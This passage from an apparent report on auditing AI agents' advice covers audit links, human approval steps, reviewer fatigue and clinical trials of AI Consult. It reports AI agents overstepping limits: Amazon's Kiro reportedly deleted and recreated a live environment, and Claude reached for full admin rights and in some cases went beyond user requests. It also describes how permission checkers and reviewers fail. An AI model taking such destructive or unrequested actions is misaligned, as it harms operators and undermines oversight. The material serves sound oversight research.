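Most of these methods rely on declared links, which a person, or a form or button they use, records when they act. The alternative is an inferred link, which someone works out afterwards from the two logs. Inference needs no cooperation from employees, so it can find advice they forgot or chose not to mention, but it also produces wrong links.

A simple program might match each change to recent answers that mention the same resource, giving more weight to answers that the same person received. It would easily match Whitlock's change, which she made five minutes after reading an answer that named the group she changed. But it might also flag an administrator who adds new analysts to the group every Monday and had just asked the agent what the group was for.

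If few changes follow an agent's advice, even a fairly accurate matcher can be wrong in most of its flags. In an invented example, employees make 10,000 changes in a week, and 300 of them follow advice. The matcher correctly flags 90% of those 300, which is 270, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,700, which is 485. Only 270 of its 755 flags, or 36%, are right.

An investigator should not treat such a flag as proof that an employee relied on the agent, because almost two-thirds of the flags are wrong. Reducing wrong flags would improve reliability more than finding the advised changes the matcher misses. If the matcher found all 300 advised changes but still wrongly flagged 5% of the others, 38% of its flags would be right. If it still found 270 but wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, 74% would be right.

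The company can still use the flags to estimate how common advice-led changes are, even if the flags don't reliably identify individual ones. If it knows the matcher's error rates, it can subtract 5% of 10,000 from the 755 flags, which leaves 255, and divide by the difference between 90% and 5% to get 300, the correct number. But the estimate depends heavily on those rates. If the matcher flags 6% of unrelated changes and the company believes it flags 5%, the same calculation gives about 414.

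Links that employees declare have different errors from those the matcher finds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that employees report the agent's advice in 60% of the 300 cases where they followed it, and mistakenly report it in 1% of the cases where they didn't. The table compares the two methods and two ways of combining them. For the combinations, we assume that the matcher's errors are unrelated to the employees' errors.

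| Links accepted | Right | Wrong | Share right | Advised changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher's flags | 270 | 485 | 36% | 30 |
| Employees' declarations | 180 | 97 | 65% | 120 |
| Either | 288 | 577 | 33% | 12 |
| Both | 162 | 5 | 97% | 138 |

A company looking for a misleading help page can examine the links that either method finds, because a wrong link wastes only a little of a reviewer's time. It should have much stronger evidence before naming an employee in an incident report, so it might require both methods to agree and then ask the employee what happened.

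The company would also have to measure the matcher's error rates. Interviewing people about a sample of flagged changes would show how many flags are wrong. Finding the changes the matcher missed is much harder. Only 30 of the 9,245 unflagged changes followed advice, so a random sample of 200 would contain fewer than one of them on average. The company would do better to take larger samples from a few sensitive systems, such as payroll access, than to spread its interviews evenly.

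### Missing, false and self-serving declarations

A person may honestly fail to declare an agent's advice because they don't know that an instruction began with an agent's answer, or because they have forgotten where an idea came from. A form that offers only "yes" and "no" leads these people to answer "no" wrongly, so it should also offer "don't know" and should not select an answer in advance.

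People can make false declarations through carelessness, for example by clicking the first option to finish a form. A reviewer can detect some of these by comparing the declaration with the agent's answer. If Whitlock cited an answer that recommended a different group, or one she opened only after making the change, the declared link would be wrong or at least incomplete.

A false declaration is harder to detect if someone has prepared it in advance. An engineer who has already decided on a risky change could ask the agent a leading question, get the answer they want and cite it as the reason. The times and contents of the two logs would agree, so the matcher would also flag the change. The two methods' errors would then be correlated, and the 97% in the table would be too high.

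Self-serving declarations can also distort a company's estimate of its agent's reliability. People may mention the agent when something goes wrong, to share the blame, and leave it out when things go well. Suppose ten of the 300 advised changes cause an incident. If all ten of those employees mention the agent, but only half of the other 290 do, the company will see ten incidents among 155 declared changes, a rate of 6.5% when the true rate is 3.3%. If employees expected punishment for relying on the agent, they might instead leave it out after an incident, and the agent would look safer than it is.

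Asking for the declaration when the person makes the change reduces this problem, because they don't yet know how it will turn out. If an outside party received the latest hash on the evening Whitlock recorded her response, hash chaining can show that nobody rewrote the response after the payroll exposure was discovered, but it can't show that she was honest when she recorded it.

Singh and colleagues warn that provenance records can have serious consequences for the organisations that keep them, which complicates their incentives, though the records can also help an organisation show that it acted properly. An employer that wants to call an incident user error may prefer not to look for the agent's answer, and a provider may be slow to hand over a log that shows its product gave bad advice. Employees who can keep a copy of their own declarations will have some evidence that doesn't depend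 on the employer or the provider.

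## Human approval steps

An audit trail can show afterwards that Dana Whitlock followed an outdated answer. An approval step could have stopped her before the forty contractors gained access to the payroll tables, but only if it applied to the change she made. Most approval steps for AI agents apply to what the agent does rather than what people do with its advice.

### Three kinds of approval

The most familiar human approval step is tool-call approval, in which an agent pauses before using a tool and a person decides whether it may continue. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe several versions in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities. OpenAI's Operator agent asks its user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each tool call.

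In advice approval, a person checks an agent's answer before it reaches others who might act on it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets Claude Code do all his coding without asking permission at each step. But when Claude Code reviews another developer's code for him, he turns the permission prompts back on and checks each review himself, because the reviews affect other teams.

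The system of record holds a proposed change until a second person authorises it, whether a person or an AI agent suggested the change.

The table applies each kind of approval to the invented dashboard example and to the events at Meta.

| Event | Tool-call approval | Advice approval | Change approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitlock adds the contractors herself (invented) | Does not apply | Checks the answer but not what she does with it | Applies |
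| The agent adds them through a tool (invented) | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
| Whitlock follows a chatbot on her own phone (invented) | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |
| Meta's agent posts its answer on the forum | Applies if posting needs permission | Applies | Does not apply |
| Meta's employee acts on the answer | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |

Only change approval covers a person who acts alone on advice. Advice approval would have applied to the unprompted post at Meta, since the engineer who requested the analysis would have had to read the answer before anyone else could see it. Tool-call approval could also have paused the post, but an engineer deciding whether an agent may post on a forum might click "allow" without checking whether the answer is right.

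Strict controls on an agent's tools can lead a person to take an action that the agent would otherwise have taken itself. Claude Code has an automatic checker that is designed never to approve sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a user who wants to send them must leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves. The checker also once stopped Claude from using a role with full administrative control when someone had asked Claude for read-only access to billing. If Claude had only recommended that role to an engineer, the checker would have had no tool call to block.

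Change approval doesn't cover cases where an agent's advice leads someone to do nothing, because only a change triggers it. A company can require a second signature before an analyst closes a security alert, but it can't require one when the analyst never opens the alert because an agent said it was unimportant.

### Amazon's missing second approval

In December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system, and Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times linked this to a 13-hour outage, citing four people familiar with the matter, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them. They also said, according to Landymore's *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, that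 the engineers did not need a second person's approval for the change, although the usual procedure called for it.

Kiro made the change itself, so this was a direct effect. But a second-approval requirement in the live system would also have applied to an engineer who typed the same commands on Kiro's advice.

Amazon called the incident "user error, not AI error". It said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. That leaves open whether the engineer approved the deletion or the permissions let Kiro proceed without asking. In a longer statement that Engadget reproduces, Amazon said the disruption affected a single service, a tool for tracking AWS costs, in one of its 39 geographic regions.

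Amazon and its employees also disagree about how many incidents there were. Employees described at least two, both without a second approval. Landymore quotes Amazon as saying that user error was the cause "in both instances", but Amazon later said the claim that a second event affected AWS was entirely false. Both statements could be true if the other incident happened elsewhere in the company.

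Amazon says its new safeguards include "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems). This could mean that colleagues must approve every change to those systems, or only that they approve who gets access. The second would help with permissions that are too broad, but an engineer with properly approved access could still act alone on bad advice.

Accounts of Amazon's rules after the March 2026 outages also conflict. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* says the company added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Roytburg that it had not added approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's infrastructure, had promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon may have added checks for all critical deployments,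 whether or not anyone used AI, which would be consistent with its denial.

A rule for critical deployments would be the better one, because a rule for AI-assisted changes depends on engineers mentioning the advice they followed.

### How often reviewers miss a dangerous request

People approve almost all the permission requests that coding agents make. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026, the company put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

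To find out what people miss, Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in these results, which it published to justify replacing most prompts with its automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and engineers may take more care with their own company's database. The decline during a session is more worrying because the setting stayed the same. But tiredness may not fully explain the decline, since testers who clicked through quickly may have been the most likely to reach the fiftieth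 prompt.

Real users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference may be that plans are easier to disagree with, since there are many reasonable ways to do a job. But the difference also suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a long series of small ones.

Interviews with developers point the same way. The 17 developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues in July and August 2025 put a lot of effort into agreeing a plan with the agent and rarely watched it work. When they reviewed the result, they relied on four shortcuts:

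- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent more when they didn't know the subject.

The last shortcut is the most troubling for approval steps. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that "they looked legit", but admitted he was no judge of Go. A company that recorded only his approval would not know that he wasn't qualified to judge the code. These are developers' own accounts of fairly small tasks, so they show how reviewers cut corners but not how often.

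People also signed documents without reading them before AI agents existed. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had signed claim denials in batches. Each signature made a denial look like a medical judgement, but did not show that the doctor had considered the patient's case.

### Wrong advice and medical judgement

Medical experiments provide better evidence on advice, because researchers can plant an error and compare the doctor's answer with the right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions,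 while the other received some in which the researchers had planted serious errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT.

In a newsletter, Patel reports that three of the six cases contained errors, and that average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. Patel calls this a 14-point reduction, but the difference between those averages is 11.6 points, so the 14-point figure may include a statistical adjustment. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were also correct 18.3 points less often with flawed advice. If the scores average all six cases, the effect on the three flawed ones was probably larger.

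In the trial, training and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT were not enough to protect the physicians. Patel concludes that education isn't the problem, but the trial can't show that because both groups had taken the course, leaving no untrained physicians to compare them with.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Making a senior engineer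 the reviewer may therefore help, but one who sees the agent's answer first could still be misled.

These experiments may exaggerate the danger in ordinary work, where errors may be rarer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence that they would have caught an occasional wrong suggestion, because accepting one might not change the overall pattern of their notes.

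One objection is that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This reply is less convincing for advice, since an answer about which group to change is much like a search result. Whitlock might learn to distrust such answers after getting a few bad ones, but she would first have to discover that they were bad, which would be hard here because her change appeared to work.

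The tester, the developer and the physician in these studies each dealt with the AI system directly, and none of the studies tested a second person reviewing a change that a colleague had made on an agent's advice. A second reviewer may do better by seeing the change fresh, or worse by assuming that the colleague has already checked it. The medical trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists this kind of diffusion of responsibility as one possible cause of uncritical acceptance.

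### What should trigger a review

Reviewers who see fewer requests can give each one more attention, so a company has to decide which changes need approval. Bengio and colleagues build their human oversight principle around this choice. They argue that people can't approve every step of a long task, so human decisions should come at defined points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They cite four triggers from a Singapore government framework: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries that users set.

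The principle covers agents' actions, but the same triggers would work for Whitlock's change. Access to everyone's salary data is high-stakes, and expanding a group from 41 to 81 members is unusual. The company could also set its own boundary, such as requiring approval whenever someone outside the payroll department gains access to payroll data.

When judging whether a change is reversible, the company should consider whether it could undo the consequences as well as the setting. An administrator can remove forty people from a group in a minute, but they will still know the salaries they have seen. The company should also check how many people and how much data a change affects, because mistakenly exposing one folder to one colleague does much less harm than exposing the payroll to forty contractors.

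People can avoid a numerical threshold without meaning to. If the company reviews any change that adds more than 20 people to a group, an administrator who adds ten contractors a day for four days won't trigger a review. Counting everyone added over the past month would fix this. The company also needs a faster route for emergencies, since engineers can't leave a website down while they wait for a signature. They could make the change at once and have a colleague review it the same day.

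Bengio and colleagues also suggest relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That could be a mistake if the company judges reliability only by the agent's own actions. Whitlock's agent looked things up without causing trouble, so it would have had an excellent record when it gave her the wrong answer.

### Who reviews, and what they see

The owner of the payroll data would be a better reviewer of Whitlock's change than another access administrator, who could confirm only that Whitlock had added the right people to the right group.

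Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing a reviewer who does not benefit from approving the output. The manager waiting for the contractors to start work would be a poor choice, even if they had enough technical knowledge. The company should also avoid targets that reward reviewers for clearing requests quickly.

A reviewer who checks the change by asking an agent may get the same wrong answer from the same outdated help page and take it as confirmation. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about giving the same prompt to two agents and feeling more confident when the agents agreed.

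It is less obvious whether to tell the reviewer that an agent suggested the change. A reviewer who knows can check the agent's sources and notice that the page is two years old. But the reviewer may also defer to the agent, as the radiologists did, or reject a good change out of distrust. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own view before they see a recommendation. The payroll owner could make a provisional decision after seeing only the proposed change, then read the agent's answer and confirm or revise that decision. This takes longer, so it makes sense only for the riskiest changes.

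The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, because the agent's explanation may not help much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. It also reports that people defer to AI more when an answer is hard to verify. An attacker might exploit this deference. Bengio and colleagues cite Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

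The access-control service could show in plain language who would gain access to what. If the request reads "Forty contractors will be able to read every employee's salary" rather than "Add 40 members to group 3318," the payroll owner can easily see the problem without knowing anything about the agent.

A signature records only that someone agreed. The company should also keep:

- the exact change that the reviewer approved, so that the approval doesn't cover anything Whitlock adds later;
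- the information on the reviewer's screen, including any agent's answer;
- the decision, which may be to approve, edit or reject, with a short reason;
- the times at which the reviewer opened the request and decided.

These details help an investigator tell whether a reviewer ignored a warning or never saw it. They can also protect the reviewer. If the service displayed only the group number, the payroll owner could show that the approval step's design was at fault.

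### Why reviewing less can work better

The evidence against approval steps comes mostly from people who handled many small requests or saw the AI system's suggestion first, so it doesn't show that careful review is useless. Anthropic says its automatic checker is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the checker let 17% through. The company acknowledges that switching to the checker could make things worse for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

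Some people review carefully. One developer in the interview study read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know how the code worked. He also knew enough to judge what he read.

Suppose a company's staff make 120 changes a day to sensitive systems, and each change takes ten minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours, a full day's work for two and a half people. Reviewing only the riskiest 12 would take two hours. If those 12 include 80% of the harmful changes, and reviewers catch 70% of the harmful changes they see, the company stops 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of all harmful changes.

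Reviewers who checked all 120 changes would have to catch 56% of the harmful ones to do as well, and the work would take 20 hours. If the volume tired them so much that they caught only 30%, the company would spend ten times as long on review and stop about half as many harmful changes.

The result depends on both assumptions. The table changes them one at a time.

| Share of harmful changes in the 12 reviewed | Share of those that reviewers catch | Share of all harmful changes stopped |
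|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 56% |
| 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 80% | 14% | 11% |
| 40% | 70% | 28% |
| 10% | 70% | 7% |

The 14% is roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. At that rate, review would achieve little even if the company chose very well which changes to review. The last row assumes the company picks the 12 at random, so this tenth of the changes would contain about a tenth of the harm.

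In the original example, 44% of harmful changes still get through. Reviewers look at 24% and fail to catch them, and the other 20% are among the 108 changes that nobody reviews. Checking a few of those 108 at random is a slow way to learn which harmful changes the selection misses. If the staff make one harmful change a day on average, one will go unreviewed about every five days. Someone who checked three of the 108 each day, and never made a mistake, would find one about every 180 working days. The company would learn more by asking, whenever a harmful change is discovered in another way, why it had not ranked among the riskiest.

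A second check adds little if it misses the same things as the first. In Anthropic's study, the automatic checker allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. If they had been as likely to refuse these commands as any others, they would have refused about 16. The checker alone would have stopped 937 commands, and adding the testers would have raised that to 943. A payroll owner who sees the consequences of a change is more likely to catch a problem the first check missed than another administrator looking at the same group number.

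### Signs that a reviewer is tiring

A company should not assume that reviewers will keep catching 70%. A change in how often a reviewer approves requests is one warning sign. Suppose a reviewer handles 60 changes a week and has usually sent back six. If the reviewer's standards and the quality of the changes stay the same, a week with no more than one rejection would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time, so such a week is worth a closer look.

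A week with unusually few rejections isn't proof of fatigue. A company with ten reviewers working 50 weeks a year has 500 weekly counts to check and should expect about seven false alarms. A gradual decline is also easy to miss from week to week. If a reviewer's rejection rate slips from 10% to 5%, a week with three rejections might not stand out, but over 12 weeks the company would see about 36 rejections instead of the expected 72. It should compare the recent rate with a fixed earlier period, because an average that updates every week would fall along with the reviewer's standards.

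Rejections may also fall for a good reason. If someone corrects the old help page, fewer engineers will propose the wrong change. The company can test this by randomly assigning similar changes to its reviewers. If only one reviewer's rejection rate falls, that reviewer is probably the cause. If everyone's falls, the changes may have improved, or the whole team may be overworked.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at other behaviour. A tired reviewer may approve as many requests as before but spend less time on each, spend as little time on complicated changes as on simple ones, or stop asking for more information when the stakes are higher. The Anthropic study also suggests comparing the beginning and end of a shift, because a daily average could hide a steep decline.

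The most direct test of a human approval step is to plant a known error and see whether the reviewer catches it. A reviewer who normally catches 70% of errors has only about a 3% chance of catching fewer than two out of five. The company must ensure that approving a planted error has no effect. In Anthropic's study, the dangerous command appeared only in the text of the prompt, so a tester who approved it did not run the command.

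Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed errors to prompt a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adjust their work to score well on the measure. Reviewers who know the company is watching their approval rate could reject a few harmless changes each week to keep it steady. A measure based on planted errors is harder to game in this way, because reviewers have to find the right change to reject.

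## Measuring whether the advice changed what happened

Planted errors can show how many bad changes a reviewer catches. To find out how many bad changes an agent's advice causes, a company has to compare what people did after seeing the advice with what they would have done without it. A link between an answer and a change doesn't provide this comparison. Dana Whitlock read the agent's answer five minutes before she added the forty contractors, and she may have truthfully recorded that she accepted it. But without the agent, she might have found the same outdated help page herself and made the same change. The feedback messages in CDS Hooks have the same weakness, because a doctor can accept a suggestion to prescribe a drug they were about to prescribe anyway.

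An investigator can ask people what they would have done without the advice, and sometimes the answer is convincing. Vyonne Njeri, who treats patients at a clinic in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until an AI tool prompted her to check his heart. According to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a specialist confirmed a heart defect, and Njeri said she would have missed it "on any other day". Her account is credible because she already had a different diagnosis in mind when the tool prompted her. An engineer explaining an outage is less reliable, because they may want the agent to share the blame.

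### Effects on actions and on outcomes

The effect of advice on action is the difference between two probabilities:

P(action | do(advice)) − P(action | do(no advice))

Here, "do" means that an experimenter decides whether the person gets the advice. The experimenter must decide because people who seek advice differ from people who don't. If administrators usually consult the agent after they have decided to change something, most of its answers will be followed by changes. Comparing these administrators with those who didn't consult it will then suggest a large effect, even if everyone ignores the answers. If the experimenter chooses at random who sees the advice, the two groups will be alike on average in what they already intended to do.

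The effect on outcomes has the same form, with an incident or a patient's recovery in place of the action. A company needs to estimate both effects because advice may change many decisions without doing harm, or change only a few and cause a serious incident.

### Why a count of incidents is misleading

In an invented experiment, a company's software randomly shows the agent's advice in half of 2,000 cases and withholds it in the rest.

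| | With advice | Without advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Changes made | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| Incidents | 18 | 10 | 8 |

The group with advice had 18 incidents and the group without it had 10, so the estimated excess is 8, or 0.8 percentage points. Counting only the incidents that followed advice would attribute all 18 to the agent.

Even that excess could be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is √(0.018 × 0.982 / 1,000 + 0.010 × 0.990 / 1,000), or about 0.53 percentage points. The 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate) is about −0.2 to +1.8 points, so the results are compatible with advice that prevents two incidents per 1,000 cases and with advice that causes 18. The effect on action is much clearer, at 20 points with an interval from about 16 to 24.

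The experiment does not show which of the 600 changes happened because of the advice. If the advice never discouraged anyone from making a change, it prompted 200 of them. At the other extreme, it could have prompted all 600 while preventing 400 other changes. The chance that a person who made a change after receiving advice would not have made it otherwise is therefore between about 33% and 100%. A court or an investigator examining a single incident would need other evidence.

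The company should also check whether the advice led to riskier changes or just to more of them. If every incident resulted from a change, then 2.5% of changes caused an incident without advice, and at that rate 600 changes would have caused 15. So about five of the eight extra incidents may have come from making more changes, and three from making riskier ones. These numbers are too small to rely on, but with more data the distinction would help the company decide whether to correct the help pages, which would reduce bad changes, or to have the agent recommend fewer unnecessary ones.

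Detecting rare harms requires very large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in incidents from 1% to 1.8%, the company would need about 3,400 cases in each group. If both rates were ten times lower, it would need about 34,000 in each. Seeing no incidents is also weak reassurance, because after 1,000 cases without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

A company that can't run such a large experiment can measure something more common than incidents, such as changes that break an access rule. It can also test the advice itself. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) argues for checking whether investment advice obeys fixed constraints before judging it by returns, which are noisy. In 24 deliberately difficult scenarios, two leading models given a bare prompt produced valid recommendations in 60%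 and 53% of runs. A test like this can find faults quickly, but it can't show whether anyone would have followed the bad recommendations.

### Four ways to make the comparison

The most direct method is to withhold advice at random, as in the invented experiment. Randomising case by case works poorly if people learn from the advice, because an engineer will apply what they learned from one answer to later cases where the software withholds advice. The company can avoid this by randomising people instead, so that some always see the advice and others never do. It will then need more cases, since the cases one person handles tend to resemble each other.

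It is unethical to randomly withhold advice, such as a warning about a patient's known allergy, if there is already good evidence that it prevents serious harm. Withholding is impractical if employees can easily get the same advice from a colleague or a personal chatbot. It is also unethical to show people advice that the experimenter knows is dangerous, unless nobody can act on it. The trial in Pakistan could include planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions because the patients were fictitious.

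A staggered rollout gives everyone the advice eventually, but in a random order. For example, a company with twelve teams could give three of them the agent each month and compare them with the teams still waiting. This suits a company that has already decided to adopt the agent but can't train everyone at once. Teams have to be compared within the same month. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) points out that a simple before-and-after comparison can confuse a tool's effect with the effects of other policy changes or general trends. A staggered rollout is a poor choice if there are only two or three teams, or if the teams share advice. It is wrong to continue on schedule once the early teams' results suggest that the agent is causing harm.

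A silent trial records an agent's advice without showing it to the people doing the work. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, lists silent trials among the steps a developer can take before a broad release. A silent trial shows what people do unaided and how often the agent advised something else, but it can't show how they would have responded to the advice.

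iAfrica's *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* describes a project that began this way. An AI system interpreted cases of fever in four districts of Uganda, and for four months the village health workers could not see its interpretations. The organisers reported very high agreement but published no percentage or number of cases. In the next phase, the workers will see the AI system's interpretation beside their own. If their decisions then change, the organisers will have to rule out other explanations, because the first phase also suffered from shortages of supplies, faulty devices and gaps in supervision.

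Silent running becomes unethical if the hidden advice identifies an emergency and nobody is prepared to act on it. The organisers should decide in advance who will watch for emergencies and when to tell the person responsible. Watching for them may be impractical if the agent produces thousands of answers a day.

The easiest method is to have people record their own decision before they see the advice. If Whitlock had written "add to sales-viewers" and then chosen "analytics-readers", the company would have good evidence that the answer changed her mind. However, people may put little effort into a first decision when they know advice is coming, or may stick to it because they have written it down. The method also can't show what would have happened if the person had acted on their first decision. It is unsuitable for emergencies, when the extra step could delay treatment or a repair, and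 for people who consult an agent because they have no idea what to do.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, measured the advice, the clinicians' responses and the patients' outcomes in a single study. They examined AI Consult, the tool Njeri used, which the clinic network Penda Health runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It may not be an agent in the sense used here, because the model only checks a clinician's notes and returns comments, but those comments are recommendations. The tool shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician can choose to open, and red for a warning they must acknowledge before continuing. Even after acknowledging a red warning, they can leave their decision unchanged.

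Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to see the tool's comments between 30 January and 18 April 2025. For the other half, it ran the tool but hid the comments. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians. OpenAI selected 108 physicians, who rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which group each note came from. From March, when the main study period began, clinicians who saw the comments made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

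Penda measured how clinicians responded by tracking the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. At first this was 35–40% both for clinicians who saw the warnings and for a silent group who didn't, so showing the warnings had made little difference. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at about 40% in the silent group, so it's unlikely that the fall would have happened anyway. But Penda coached only the clinicians who had the tool, so the study measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

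The share of visits that began with a red warning also fell, from 45% to 35%, while the silent group stayed at 45–50%. Korom and colleagues think this suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that didn't trigger warnings. Their notes became longer, and the physicians who rated the visits could judge only what was in the notes. Ratings by two OpenAI models showed 19% and 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may have been larger in the models' ratings because an AI system was also checking the notes as clinicians wrote them.

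The evidence on patients was much weaker. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. Some of the other measures may have reflected patients' expectations more than their health. For example, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

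Staff filed twelve patient safety reports, seven about patients in the AI Consult group and five about patients in the silent group. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, though the counts alone might suggest it had. In three of the seven AI Consult cases, they concluded that following the tool's warnings would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. One of those three patients was an infant who died early in the study, when the software did not display red warnings reliably. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the warnings.

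A young adult in the silent group who had chest pain also died. AI Consult had produced several red warnings that the patient's heart and lungs needed closer checks, but the clinician could not see them. Withholding the tool's comments was defensible because Penda did not yet have good evidence that the tool helped patients. Still, the death is a reason to have someone watch for urgent warnings during a silent trial.

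OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and nearly all the authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. Assignment was random and the physicians didn't know the group assignments, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't make the results independent.

### The later trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial designed mainly to test whether patients benefited. The Gates Foundation funded it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, though some authors again worked for Penda. Between April and July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician could not realistically switch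 between having the tool and not having it. This time, Penda offered no extra incentives to follow the advice.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and deaths. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result was not statistically significant.

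WEMU reports an adjusted "23% decrease in treatment failures", which is misleading without the raw figures. Before adjustment, slightly more patients had a treatment failure in the AI Consult group than in the control group. The adjustment is reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly between clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI Consult patients but only 401 of the control patients. If failures were more common at clinics like that one, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. But the adjustment reverses the direction of a result based on 196 failures, so it would be unwise to put much weight on either figure.

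Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers decided not to extend their trial.

As in the earlier study, the tool had a clearer effect on the clinicians' work. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI Consult. The panel also rated 92% of 1,000 red warnings as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. These figures show how often clinicians acted in line with the advice, but not how often it changed what they did. The researchers switched the tool off for the control group instead of running it silently, so there is no comparable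 figure for how often clinicians would have done the same things unprompted.

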